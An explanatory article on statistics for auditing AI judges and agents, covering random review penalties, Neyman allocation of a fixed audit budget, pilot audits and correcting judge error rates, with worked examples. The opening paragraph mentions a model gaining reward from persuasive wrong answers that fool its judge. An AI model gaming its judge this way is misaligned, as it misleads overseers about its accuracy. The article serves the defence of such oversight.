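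Under the proposal, both the model and the judge can lose some reward when random review exposes an error. This penalty deters errors only if it outweighs what the model gains from a persuasive wrong answer and falls on wrong answers more often than on right ones. Agarwal and colleagues have not tested the review scheme in training. They warn against recording unreviewed answers as correct and note that the weighted estimate measures the reviewer's verdicts, which may be wrong.

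Suppose a company applies the scheme to the agent that does serious harm once in 10,000 actions. Out of a million actions, 100 are harmful. The judge flags 10,000 actions, including 80 of the harmful ones. Reviewers check all the flagged actions and 1% of the rest. They will probably find none of the other 20 harmful actions, and if they find one, it counts as 100 because they checked only 1 in 100. The estimated total is right on average, with a typical error of 44. If the company treated unreviewed actions as harmless, it would count about 80 every time and never learn that it was missing 20.

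### Dividing a fixed audit budget

In that example, reviewers check 19,900 actions. A company could divide the same number of reviews differently. Neyman allocation, a standard method in survey statistics, minimises the variance of an overall estimate by giving group $j$ a number of audits

$$n_j \propto N_j S_j,$$

where $N_j$ is the size of the group and $S_j$ is the standard deviation of its outcomes.

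| Use of 19,900 reviews | Flagged actions reviewed | Other actions reviewed | Harmful actions found | Typical error in estimated total of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sample | 199 | 19,701 | 2 | 70 |
| Every flag plus 1% of the rest | 10,000 | 9,900 | 80 | 44 |
| Neyman allocation | 3,320 | 16,580 | 27 | 37 |

If the company only wants to know how often its agent does harm, it should review a third of the flagged actions and spend the rest of the budget on actions the judge passed. If it also wants to stop or undo the harm, reviewing every flagged action is worth the small loss of precision.

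Neyman allocation requires the failure rate in each group, which the company doesn't know in advance. It can estimate the rates from a random pilot audit, but a pilot of 5,000 unflagged actions has a 90% chance of finding no harm. If it finds none, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and the formula allocates no further audits to that group. *Transport-Safe Evaluation* therefore sets a minimum audit probability for every case.

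When failures are common, how the company divides its follow-up checks hardly matters. If it has 600 checks for 10,000 conversations and the lenient judge passes 80% of them, Neyman allocation puts 500 checks on passed conversations and 100 on failed ones. Proportional allocation, which divides checks by group size, gives 480 and 120. Both give a typical error of 1.6 points, compared with 1.9 for an equal split. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that equal division can oversample small groups, and finds that proportional allocation gives the best guarantee among fixed plans when the variances are unknown.

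A pilot needs many cases to reduce variance much. In simulations in *Transport-Safe Evaluation*, uniform auditing had 7.7% more variance than the ideal allocation. Using a pilot to set the allocation reduced this excess only to 7.6% with 20,000 cases, but to 1.8% with 500,000.

A pilot can also show which of the judge's mistakes matter most. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audited 350 LinkedIn records that a Qwen model had labelled. After weighting, there were 22 missed cases for every false positive, and the misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias, so the researchers audited unflagged records next. When they improved the labels with an extra rule, the ratio fell to 2.7. It was then unclear from the pilot which kind of error caused more bias, so they split the next audits between flagged and unflagged records.

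A company that corrects its judge with the Rogan–Gladen formula has to divide its labels between known successes and known failures. Lee and colleagues give an approximate rule for a judge that is accurate on both:

$$\frac{\text{labelled failures}}{\text{labelled successes}} \approx \left(\frac{1}{\text{pass rate}} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}.$$

With a pass rate of 80%, a specificity $q_0$ of 0.90 and a sensitivity $q_1$ of 0.95, the company should label about 35 failures for every 100 successes.

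The best way to divide audits among groups also depends on whether the company wants one overall figure or a separate figure for each group. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes an audit of an AI system that matches patients to clinical trials. The auditors took about a quarter of their sample from each of four groups, although the largest group contained 82% of the cases and the smallest only 4%. They then reweighted the results to estimate overall agreement. If outcomes vary about equally within each group, 100 audits divided this way estimate the overall figure only as precisely as 36 random audits would. But the smallest group gets about 25 audits, compared with about four in a random sample of 100.
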